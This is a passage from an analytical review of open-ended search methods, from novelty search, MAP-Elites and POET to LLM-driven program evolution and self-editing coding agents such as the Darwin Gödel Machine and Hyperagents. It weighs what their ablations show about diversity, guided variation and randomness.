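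Taylor claims that his five requirements are sufficient as well as necessary, but he cites no artificial system that meets them all and keeps innovating. The requirements are also loose enough that one could say almost any stalled system lacked one of them, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a testable theory.

Engineers usually want evolution to solve a particular problem, so they also have to impose a goal from outside. Taylor leaves open how to do that while maintaining selection pressure for the population to change at every step.

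## Evolutionary algorithms that preserve diversity

The simplest way to evolve a robot's controller or a computer program is to score every candidate, copy the best ones with random changes, and repeat. This often works for a while and then stalls, even though the mutations continue.

One reason is that the population becomes uniform. If one candidate in a population of 250 leaves twice as many offspring as each of the others, and its descendants inherit the advantage, they will make up about half the population after eight generations and more than 99% after 16. From then on, nearly every new candidate is a slight variation on the same design. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) lists several remedies researchers have tried, such as raising the mutation rate when progress stops. These often help, but most searches still settle early on one or a few good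 solutions.

Following the score can also lead a search away from the solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. To escape, you first have to push them further in, so a score that rewarded pulling them apart would penalise the right move. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive. A large enough mutation can sometimes get a search out of a dead end, and researchers in running-time theory calculate how long that takes. The methods below instead change which candidates survive.

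### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's novelty search ignores the goal when it chooses parents. It scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from behaviour already seen:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the candidate's behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier candidates, and dist is the distance between two behaviours. With k = 2, a candidate at distances 1 and 3 from its nearest neighbours scores 2, and one at distances 10 and 14 scores 12. Candidates that score above a threshold join the archive, which makes the search less likely to return to old behaviours.

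Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots that had a limited time to drive through a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. Novelty search compared robots by where they finished, a conventional search scored them by how close to the goal they finished, and a third search chose parents at random. All three searches mutated the networks in the same way and could test up to 250,000 robots per run. In the hard maze, dead ends led close to the goal, and the real route first led away from it.

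| How the search chose parents | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| At random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the medium maze, novelty search also needed about a third as many tests as the conventional search. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was no better than ignoring the robots' behaviour. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) similarly reports that neither a conventional nor a random search solved its most deceptive maze in 100 runs.

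How well novelty search works depends on how the researcher describes behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in opposite corners could count as identical, and the search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. The search did better when they divided the maze into 16 squares and recorded only the square where each robot finished, but it still needed about three times as many tests to solve the maze as it did with exact positions.

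Novelty search also depended on the maze's outer walls, which forced robots to learn to navigate in order to reach anywhere new. When the researchers removed two of these walls, a robot could be novel just by wandering into empty space in a new direction. Novelty search then solved the maze in five of 100 runs, compared with two for the conventional search, a difference that could easily be chance.

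### MAP-Elites

Novelty search does not reward improving a behaviour it has already found. Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites rewards performance, but candidates compete only with others that have similar features. The user picks a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far whose features fall within that cell's range.

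The algorithm fills some cells with random candidates, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates a copy of its occupant, and measures the copy's features and performance. The copy takes the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or the current occupant performs worse.

The table follows three such insertions on a grid of four cells, where the numbers are the robots' speeds.

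| | Short, light | Short, heavy | Tall, light | Tall, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | empty | empty | 3 |
| After insertion 1 | 5 | 1 | empty | 3 |
| After insertion 2 | 5 | 1 | empty | 6 |
| After insertion 3 | 5 | 1 | empty | 6 |

- Insertion 1: a mutated copy of the short, light robot turns out short and heavy, with a speed of 1. It is the slowest robot so far, but its cell is empty, so it stays.
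- Insertion 2: a mutated copy of that slow robot turns out tall and heavy, with a speed of 6. It replaces the robot with a speed of 3.
- Insertion 3: a mutated copy of the new tall, heavy robot turns out short and light, with a speed of 4. That cell already holds a robot with a speed of 5, so the algorithm discards the copy.

A search that kept only the fastest robot would have discarded the robot with a speed of 1 and missed this route to a speed of 6. The cell for tall, light robots may never be filled, because such robots may be physically impossible.

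Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that had to detect whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained an object. The features were a network's connection cost and how clearly it divided into modules. They ran 20 trials each of MAP-Elites, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling, and a version of novelty search that also rewards candidates for outperforming their neighbours. MAP-Elites filled the most cells and found better networks. It even beat the ordinary algorithm at finding the single best network, although that algorithm selected only for performance. The researchers also traced the ancestry of four networks, whose lineages had often passed through distant parts of the grid. They described these data as preliminary and planned to redo the experiments.

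With a fixed grid, MAP-Elites can no longer improve once every reachable cell holds the best possible candidate.

### POET

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tried to remove this limit by evolving the problems along with the solutions. Their problems are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground, and their solutions are agents, neural networks that control a simulated two-legged walker. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, then repeats three steps:

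1. It mutates courses whose agents are already doing well. It keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents, and gives priority to those least like earlier ones.
2. It trains each agent on its own course.
3. It regularly tries agents on each other's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

In one run, an agent on flat ground learned to move forward while kneeling. POET put a copy of it on a new course with small stumps, where the copy eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the standing agent back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349. With the same amount of training, the kneeling agent reached 309.

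To test whether this process was necessary, Wang and colleagues used the same training method to train new agents directly on individual courses that POET had generated and solved. An agent needed a score of 230 to count as successful. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. Agents lost 100 points for falling, so they learned to stand still in front of obstacles.

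The researchers also trained agents on sequences of courses that gradually became more like the target, with as much computation as POET had used on the chain of courses leading to that target. This often worked for the easiest of three difficulty levels but not for the two harder ones.

These comparisons favour POET, because the targets came only from courses it had solved. POET is not guaranteed to solve any particular course it is given. A comparison with a version of POET that never moved agents between courses was fairer, because both versions invented their own courses. The version without transfers solved no courses at the highest difficulty level.

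The original POET eventually runs out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) counted the courses that posed a new challenge to every agent so far and that some agent later solved. In the original system, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Mutation continued, but a short list of numbers, such as stump height and gap width, described each course, and few new combinations remained.

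In the enhanced version, a small neural network generates the terrain, and mutations can add parts to this network, so the terrain can become increasingly detailed. A course counts as novel if the agents' performance on it ranks them in a new order. New courses kept appearing throughout runs of 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. The researchers attribute the slowdown to harder courses that take longer to learn. They expect even this version to stop producing new courses once it has used up the kinds of ground its walker can physically cross.

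### Evolution strategies

POET trains its agents with evolution strategies. This method makes many slightly different copies of one network, scores them, uses the scores to adjust the original, and then discards the copies, so the method itself doesn't preserve diversity.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) gives the update in this form:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α · (1/N) · (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N)

- θₜ is the list of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) at step t.
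- εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- Copy i has the weights θₜ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the random changes.
- Zᵢ is copy i's reward minus the average reward of all N copies, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards.
- α sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network has a single weight, 1.0, with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.05. Two copies are given ε = +1 and ε = −1, so their weights are 1.1 and 0.9. If they receive rewards of 6 and 4, Z is +1 for the first and −1 for the second. The average of Zε is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, so the weight rises to 1.05, towards the better copy.

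All the exploration here comes from noise. If σ were zero, the copies would be identical, and their rewards would give no information about which way to move. But the noise is only a way to estimate the slope of the reward, and a deterministic program could do that by changing one weight at a time. This would take about a billion tests per step for a model with a billion weights, while random changes to all the weights at once give a rough estimate from far fewer.

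Many researchers nevertheless believed that evolution strategies could not cope with models of that size. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports the first successful use of the method to fine-tune (train further for a particular purpose) all the weights of language models that have billions of weights. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, often with a method called GRPO, which has a single model write several answers to the same question, then uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. Evolution strategies also rely on random variation, but they vary the model rather than its answers.

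Later work on evolution strategies has mixed results. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* reports that they match GRPO's accuracy but change the weights differently. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that they give a model broader reasoning coverage than GRPO does. Coverage usually means the share of problems that a model can solve in at least one of many attempts. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) notes that Qiu and colleagues, who found that evolution strategies outperformed GRPO, relied mostly on one dataset. It also reports that the method makes a model lose abilities it had before.

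One possible cause of the forgetting is random drift in the weights. Under the update formula, a weight that has no effect on the reward still moves at random by about α/√N per step, which is a tenth of α with 100 copies. This drift doesn't harm performance on the new task, but over many steps it could damage whatever else the weight was useful for.

Some researchers now use the noise only to generate variety. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes a method in which each randomly altered copy of a model answers a question once, and the majority answer is treated as correct. The main model then learns from the answers by a gradient method, without moving towards the altered copies' weights.

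### Keeping differences or adding errors

Experiments with evolution strategies can separate the effect of noise from the effect of keeping diverse candidates. In the 2020 experiments, Wang and colleagues took courses from the early, middle and late parts of POET's runs. They trained agents directly on each course with evolution strategies or a standard reinforcement learning method, using as much computation as POET had used to solve it. Both methods could solve early courses, but they did much worse than POET on middle ones and failed on late ones. POET had solved all of these courses with the same evolution strategies, to which it added a varied set of courses and agents and a rule for moving agents between courses.

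The maze experiment supports the same conclusion, because its searches all had the same mutations and differed only in how they chose parents. Novelty search, MAP-Elites and POET all keep candidates that a single ranking would eliminate, and none of them needs more frequent or less accurate copying to do so. An archive keeps by design the kind of damaged candidate that survived only by luck in Avida.

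These results strengthen claim A, that improvement needs variation. On deceptive problems, the process must produce differences and also keep some that don't yet look useful. The results don't support claim C, that variation must come from error. They don't test claim B either, because all these methods draw their changes at random and nobody compared them with versions that didn't. A system could fill the cells of a grid with deliberately designed candidates or, as some recent systems do, with ones proposed by a language model.

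### Diversity as insurance

An archive might also be useful if the world changes in a way nobody foresaw. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that evolution prepares organisms for such changes better than current machine learning prepares its systems. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. For example, a farmer can estimate the risk of a dry summer from past records, but nobody in the Stone Age could have estimated when someone would invent the computer chip.

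According to Lehman and colleagues, developers usually "anticipate and train", meaning they collect the problems they expect, train one system on them and release it. Evolution instead "diversifies and filters". It produces many kinds of organism with different ways of surviving, and those that fail under later conditions die out. Organisms also create new situations for each other, and evolution can change anything about them, including how they learn. The researchers cite zebra mussels, which reached North America's Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and thrived there. They doubt that a self-driving car trained only in the United States would cope as well in Britain.

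But a model trained on enough varied data may also handle situations its developers never considered. Lehman and colleagues respond that large models still invent references and make surprising mistakes, and that no theory guarantees sensible behaviour far from the training data. In their example, a network has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by size and shape. If an unknown species resembles the edible ones, the network may classify it as safe, even though the wise choice is to leave it alone.

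This example is most convincing when applied to a narrowly trained network. If a model is trained on a large part of what people have written, its data probably include advice not to eat unfamiliar mushrooms, so it could apply a general rule for dealing with the unknown. Such a model also benefits indirectly from diversity, since its training data record what many different people tried and learned. Lehman and colleagues concede that the failures of current models are "a moving target", and a list of failures compiled in early 2025 can't show what later models will be unable to do.

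The biological evidence is also incomplete, because it includes the successful zebra mussels but not the species that arrived somewhere new and died out. Diversity mostly protects the population, not its members. Suppose each of 20 designs has a 10% chance of surviving some shock. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is about 88%, but on average 18 will fail. If they all share the same weakness, the probability that any survives is only 10%. Keeping diverse candidates therefore helps when losing most of them is acceptable and they differ in the ways that turn out to matter. It helps less when people depend on a single candidate, as passengers in a self-driving car do.

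A single design can also prepare for unforeseen problems by including spare capacity. Lehman and colleagues themselves give the example of an aeroplane that carries more fuel than its route requires, which helps in many emergencies that nobody predicted. They knew of no work that had used open-ended search to address this kind of uncertainty directly. To test their claim, researchers would have to expose a diverse population and a broadly trained model to the same changes, chosen by someone who had designed neither.

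## Programs and agents rewritten by language models

Most random changes to a computer program break it. Changing one random character in a program that adds up a list of prices will probably stop it from running and will almost never make it faster. A language model can read the same program and suggest changes a programmer might try, such as storing a total that the program keeps recalculating.

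These changes are guided, but the software usually still picks the words by a random draw, controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0 it always takes the most probable word, and at higher temperatures less probable words have a better chance. An experimenter can therefore remove this randomness without reducing the model's knowledge, whereas nobody can remove the randomness of mutation in a cell this way.

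The computer copies the old program exactly and the model then deliberately edits the copy, so the changes don't come from copying errors either. Even an edit that makes the program worse is a bad decision rather than a copying error. If such systems improve, they are evidence against claim C, that variation must come from error.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. People write most of a program and leave one short function for the system to improve. FunSearch then repeats three steps:

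1. It takes a few high-scoring versions of the function from a database and shows them to a language model, in order from worst to best.
2. The model writes another version to continue the series.
3. The computer runs the new version and scores the result. Versions that produce a valid answer join the database.

FunSearch divides its database into several separate populations. From time to time it empties the worse half and restarts each one with a good program from a surviving population. The researchers used this method to find a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The largest set known before had 496.

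AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a similar loop with stronger models and can edit whole files. Its database combines separate populations with a grid like the one in MAP-Elites. One of its results is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previously known method for such matrices.

The AlphaEvolve team also tested a version without evolution, which gave the model the same starting program every time. The model still wrote many different programs, but none could build on an earlier one, and this version did clearly worse on two sets of mathematical problems. The ablation shows that inheritance matters, since the model could not reach the best programs in a single step from the original. It doesn't test whether improvement needs variation (claim A) or whether the variation must be random or blind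 (claim B), because both versions had plenty of variation and drew it from the same informed model.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use one program to improve another. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a program improve itself. They started with a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code. Because the agent is code, it can edit a copy of itself. It tests each change and doesn't need the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires.

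The first agent used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could only display or overwrite a whole file. The system then went through 80 iterations of these steps, each producing one new agent:

1. It draws a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another model, o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code.
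4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140. (The test had fewer stages on the second benchmark below.)
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score, α, and on n, the number of its children that can still edit code. Each agent has a weight

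w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its probability of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Score | Children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |

Agent C has the best score, but the system is more likely to pick B, which has no children yet. Even A has some chance.

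Zhang and colleagues ran the system separately on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On 50 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14% to 38%.

The language model inside the agent never changed, so these gains came from the code around it. For instance, the agents acquired tools for viewing and replacing particular lines, and began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, point to two agents that both gained a finer editing tool but scored 23.3% and 40.5%. The benefit of a sensible change evidently depended on how it was implemented, so it helped to try more than one way.

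The best SWE-bench agent also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved 59.5% of tasks, while the first agent solved 19% with the same model. The Polyglot agent, which was tested with o3-mini during the search, transferred less well. With two Claude models it beat the first agent by only 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points, so much of the Polyglot gain may have been specific to o3-mini.

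In the line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent, the agents created at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but their descendants later beat every earlier agent. This resembles the Avida lineage that lost NAND just before it evolved EQU, but nobody undid the edits made at those two iterations to check whether the later improvements depended on them. The drops could also be partly due to chance, since the score of an agent that solves about 30% of 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points.

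### What the archive contributes

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions. The Polyglot scores below are for the 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy: the parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor: the first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |

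The version without an archive made almost no progress. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence for open-ended exploration, in which a search keeps a varied stock of candidates to build on. But removing the archive also removes selection by score and backtracking. Each new agent replaces its parent unless it can no longer edit code, so if an edit halves the agent's score, the next edit has to start from the worse agent.

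The greedy version helps to separate the benefit of keeping the best agent from that of building on inferior ones, because it always builds on the best agent so far. On SWE-bench, the full system beat the version without an archive by 27 points, and the greedy version gained 16.7 of those points. On Polyglot, it gained 16 of 24. About two thirds of the archive's apparent benefit thus came from keeping the best agent, which leaves roughly ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot for building on the others.

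Even that remainder is uncertain, because eight points on Polyglot is only four tasks. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs on that benchmark only for the full system, which averaged 40.7% over three runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The comparison also matched the number of iterations but not the spending. A SWE-bench run of the full system cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive or with a fixed editor cost about $10,000.

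Luck in testing may also explain part of the difference. The agent with the highest score often just happened to do well on the test tasks. The best Polyglot agent, for example, scored 38% on the tasks used to choose it but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14% on both. A greedy search keeps building on a lucky agent until another one beats its score. A search that spreads its attempts over many parents is less affected by one lucky score, whether or not the inferior agents contain useful ideas.

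Having the first agent make every edit lowered performance about as much as greedy selection did. Under that setup, 32.5% of the new SWE-bench agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% when agents edited themselves. The system improved partly by getting better at producing variation, which blind mutation can't do.

These results support a version of claim A, that a search needs alternatives and a way to choose among them. They give weaker support to the idea that a search must also keep inferior candidates. The edits were guided, which counts against the part of claim B that requires variation to be blind. But Zhang and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 1, so their comparisons can't show whether the guided edits also had to be random.

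### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions that told o1 how to look for improvements, and no agent could change them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that can edit the whole program, including itself. The rule for choosing parents, the tests and the underlying model stayed fixed in the main experiments.

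The researchers had the system improve at two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements, and the robot learns movements that score well. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test the agent had to write a new formula to make it raise its body as high as possible.

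They ran each method five times for 100 iterations. The table gives the median test score, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Fixed editor | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |

The intervals are wide. Zhang and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly resampling the five results, and with so few results such an interval normally stretches from the worst run to the best. If these do, every run with the archive beat every run without it on both tasks, so the archive probably helps. But the size of the benefit is very uncertain. On paper review, a run with the archive could beat a run without it by as little as 0.03 or as much as 0.75.

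The median of 0.0 on paper review without the archive also exaggerates the difference in judgement. The first agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so a typical run without the archive probably ended with an agent that still couldn't give a usable answer, and much of the full system's 0.710 came from fixing the format.

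This ablation has the same weakness as the earlier one. Each new agent becomes the next parent whatever its score, so the search loses selection and backtracking as well as diversity. The unselected chain of edits did badly here, but this result can't establish that the lack of diversity was the cause.

Another experiment gives clearer evidence about guidance. The researchers froze editing parts that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards, then gave them 50 iterations to build an agent that grades solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The median score rose by 0.620 (0.550–0.660), but it didn't rise with the original editing part (0.0–0.130). Both searches started from the same task-solving part, kept an archive and had the same number of attempts, so the difference came from the quality of the proposed changes.

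However, better guidance may mainly save time. When the researchers let the editing parts keep changing for 200 iterations, a search that started from evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and one that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues say that their results come from finite benchmarks with fixed tasks and "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". A fixed benchmark can't establish unbounded improvement, because no agent can score above 100%. The Darwin Gödel Machine bars an agent with a perfect score from becoming a parent. To keep improving, such a system would also need a supply of new tasks, as POET has, and Zhang and colleagues list this as future work.

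### Improvement without selection by score

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) suggests that a chain of edits does not always do badly without selection. Its system, built from a modified version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent, has two lines of descent and uses no benchmark score to guide the search. In each generation, an agent receives a copy of its own code and records of the most recent edits in both lines, including the commands that failed. The agent edits and checks the copy. The copy then replaces the agent, regardless of how well it does other tasks.

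One line has instructions to develop abilities that the agent lacks, and the other has instructions to get better at changing its approach when a plan fails. After ten generations, Yang and colleagues tested the final agent from each line on three coding benchmarks, using two families of language models, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4. Of the 12 scores, ten were higher than the first agent's, one was the same and one was lower. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, where one final GPT agent scored 55.1%, compared with 43.8% for the first agent.

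In the Price equation, nearly all of this improvement falls under the transmission term, because each agent had exactly one successor and none could spread at another's expense. This counts against claim A if variation means differences among complete agents that compete for survival. But within a single edit, the model can try a change, run a check, find a fault and repair it, so some variation and selection may have occurred during editing. Ten generations are also too few to show that such a chain can keep improving.

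Yang and colleagues ran two other searches that did use scores, from ten coding tasks. A linear search always revised the latest agent, while an archive search could revise any earlier one. After ten revisions, the researchers took the highest-scoring agent from each search and tested it on other tasks.

| Models and benchmark | Linear search | Archive search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 77.3% | 76.4% |
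| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Multilingual | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek V4, SWE-bench Verified | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek V4, SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.3% | 70.0% |

The linear search won three of the four comparisons by one or two tasks each, and the archive search won the other by five. These differences are too small to show that either search is better, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine the archive more than doubled the final score. The archive may have mattered less here because these searches were much shorter and had less time to go wrong, or because the newer models make fewer ruinous edits. An archive is most useful when a search often needs to return to an earlier agent, and almost half of the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on SWE-bench could no longer edit code.

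The ablations of SelfSearch had small effects. Removing the records of earlier edits lowered the average score on SWE-bench Verified by 2.1 points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek. Having the first agent make every edit lowered it by 1.7 and 2.9 points. Each average covers two agents on 120 tasks, so the losses amount to four to seven of 240 attempts, and another search could easily give a different result. Both ablations removed something that could make the edits better informed, so they bear on guidance. They don't test diversity, because neither removed one of the two lines. The models ran at a temperature of 1 throughout, so SelfSearch doesn't show whether the edits had to be random.

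In AREX-2, another system from late 2026, a single model improves a solution by reflecting on it at length, without a population. Whether this contradicts claim A depends on what happens during the reflection. If the model considers several possible changes and rejects most of them, it still chooses among differing candidates, though they exist only in its reasoning. If it works out each revision directly from the faults of the last one, the process is closer to gradient descent. In either case the changes are informed, which counts against the need for blind variation but leaves open whether chance must play some part.

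### A record of failures

*MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared memory to Hyperagents. After each test, a language model briefly describes the change that was made, such as adding a retry when an answer has the wrong format. The system stores this description with the resulting rise or fall in score. Before the next edit, the editing agent receives up to five changes that helped and the five that did the most harm, all from edits to other parents. Every ten generations, an auditor model lists kinds of change that the search has neglected. It is given the stored records but not the task.

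The researchers added these parts one at a time on paper review and ran each version five times. With only the successful changes in memory, the median score on the validation tasks was 0.69. It rose to 0.73 with the failed ones added, to 0.78 with three proposals instead of one, and to 0.83 with the auditor. A version with three proposals but no memory or auditor reached 0.72.

Mistakes are useful in this system because a failed edit provides information that helps guide the next one. They don't supply the variation from which improvements come, which is what claim C requires.

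Bhutani and colleagues tested whether the content of the failures mattered by replacing them with shuffled records of the same length. The score on Polyglot fell from 0.45 to 0.38. This drop is hard to interpret because the agent in the full system had also switched to a different language model for solving the tasks. When the researchers kept the original model throughout, the full system scored 0.34, compared with 0.28 for their version of Hyperagents.

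The auditor's results give some support to claim A. With the same task-solving model, adding the auditor raised the Polyglot score from 0.30 to 0.34, apparently by pushing the search towards kinds of change the search had missed. The system adds this variety deliberately, by looking for gaps in its own records, rather than by chance.

*MetaShare* also includes a partial test of whether proposals need to be random. The editing model ran at a temperature of 0 when it made one proposal per generation, and at 0, 0.45 and 0.75 when it made three on Polyglot. The system tested only one of the three, picked at random from those that passed some mechanical checks, so most of the edits it tested probably came from the two random settings. With the memory switched off, the one-proposal and three-proposal versions both scored 0.28.

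Adding randomness to the proposals made no measurable difference on Polyglot. Using three proposals did help on paper review when the memory was on, but it also gave the system three chances to produce an edit that passed the checks, so the gain may not have come from randomness. The result is evidence that a language model's proposals need not be random, but it doesn't rule out a need for randomness elsewhere in the search, since other steps may still have involved chance.

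## Neural networks trained with and without added randomness

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the code around a language model but didn't change the model, whereas training a neural network changes the network's weights. Gradient descent calculates each change from the loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs, so in principle it doesn't need rival candidates or randomness. But it can get stuck, and differences among the network's parts can prevent that.

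### Identical units and saddle points

Gradient descent can't make two identical parts of a network differ. For example, a network might have one input and two hidden units between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies the input by an incoming weight and passes on the result if it is positive. The network then multiplies what each unit passes on by that unit's outgoing weight and adds the products to get the output.

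Suppose all four weights are 0.5, the input is 1 and the correct output is 1. The network outputs (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, which is 0.5 too low. If the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1, every weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The units are still identical, so they receive identical updates at every later step too, and adding more units like them would make the network no more capable than it would be with one.

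If one incoming weight starts at 0.6 instead, the output is 0.55 and the error is 0.45. That unit's outgoing weight then rises by 0.027 and the other's by only 0.0225, so the units become less alike. In a network with many inputs, they could go on to detect different things. The 0.6 doesn't have to be random, and some kinds of randomness don't help. Training usually calculates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, but identical units stay identical because both receive the same batch.

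Gradient descent can also stop at a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, like the height of the ground around a mountain pass. For the loss x² − y² and a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 1.2. If y starts at exactly 0, it stays there while x shrinks, and the descent ends at the saddle. If y starts at 0.001, it passes 1 after 38 steps and the loss keeps falling.

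A programmer could avoid randomness by always starting y at 0.001. In a network with many weights, though, a fixed nudge might point at right angles to the way down, whereas a random nudge almost never would. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du et al., 2017) constructs losses with a series of saddles, on which even descent from a random start needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Occasional random nudges make the growth much slower. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin et al., 2017) proves that with such nudges, the number of steps grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the number of weights.

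Both papers compare training with random nudges to training with no nudges. Nudging one weight at a time in a fixed order could also work, but in a large network it might be as impractical as it would be for evolution strategies.

*Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping et al., 2021) tested whether random batches help networks do well on new data, as many researchers believed. Geiping and colleagues calculated every gradient from the whole training set. With longer training, a limit on step size and an added penalty, their networks classified about 96% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about the same as networks trained on random batches. In the same year, Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch training usually reaches a state in which its steps are slightly too large to be stable. The loss then jumps up and down from step to step but still falls over longer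 periods, so training can fluctuate without added noise.

These experiments trained each network on one fixed dataset, but the strongest recent argument for noise is about networks that have to keep learning new things.

### Networks that stop learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues argue in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Nature, 2024) that sustained deep learning "requires a random, non-gradient component". They studied loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning new tasks. This is different from forgetting old tasks and from the loss of variety in what language models write.

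The main test, Continual ImageNet, uses a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task is to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The network makes 250 passes through 1,200 training images, then is tested on 200 new ones before moving on to another pair. The 1,000 kinds of object give about half a million possible pairs. The tasks don't get harder on average, so falling scores mean the network is losing its ability to learn.

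Dohare and colleagues ran each method 30 times. Networks trained in the ordinary way classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did worse than a linear network or only slightly better, depending on the step size. A linear network adds up weighted pixel values and has no hidden units to learn useful features.

Three changes accompanied the decline when the researchers looked inside networks that were learning to read handwritten digits with scrambled pixels:

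- Some units died. A common kind of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If this happens for every example, the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, so gradient descent can't revive it. In one setting, up to 25% of units were dead after 800 tasks.
- Weights grew larger, which can slow learning.
- More units became redundant, because combinations of other units could produce nearly the same signals.

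Dead and redundant units make the network less varied than it was at the start, when its weights were small random numbers. Dohare and colleagues therefore tried to keep restoring that initial variety.

### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the usual method of calculating a network's gradients. Dohare and colleagues add a second process, which keeps replacing the least useful hidden units. After every update, it revises each unit's utility score, u:

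u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

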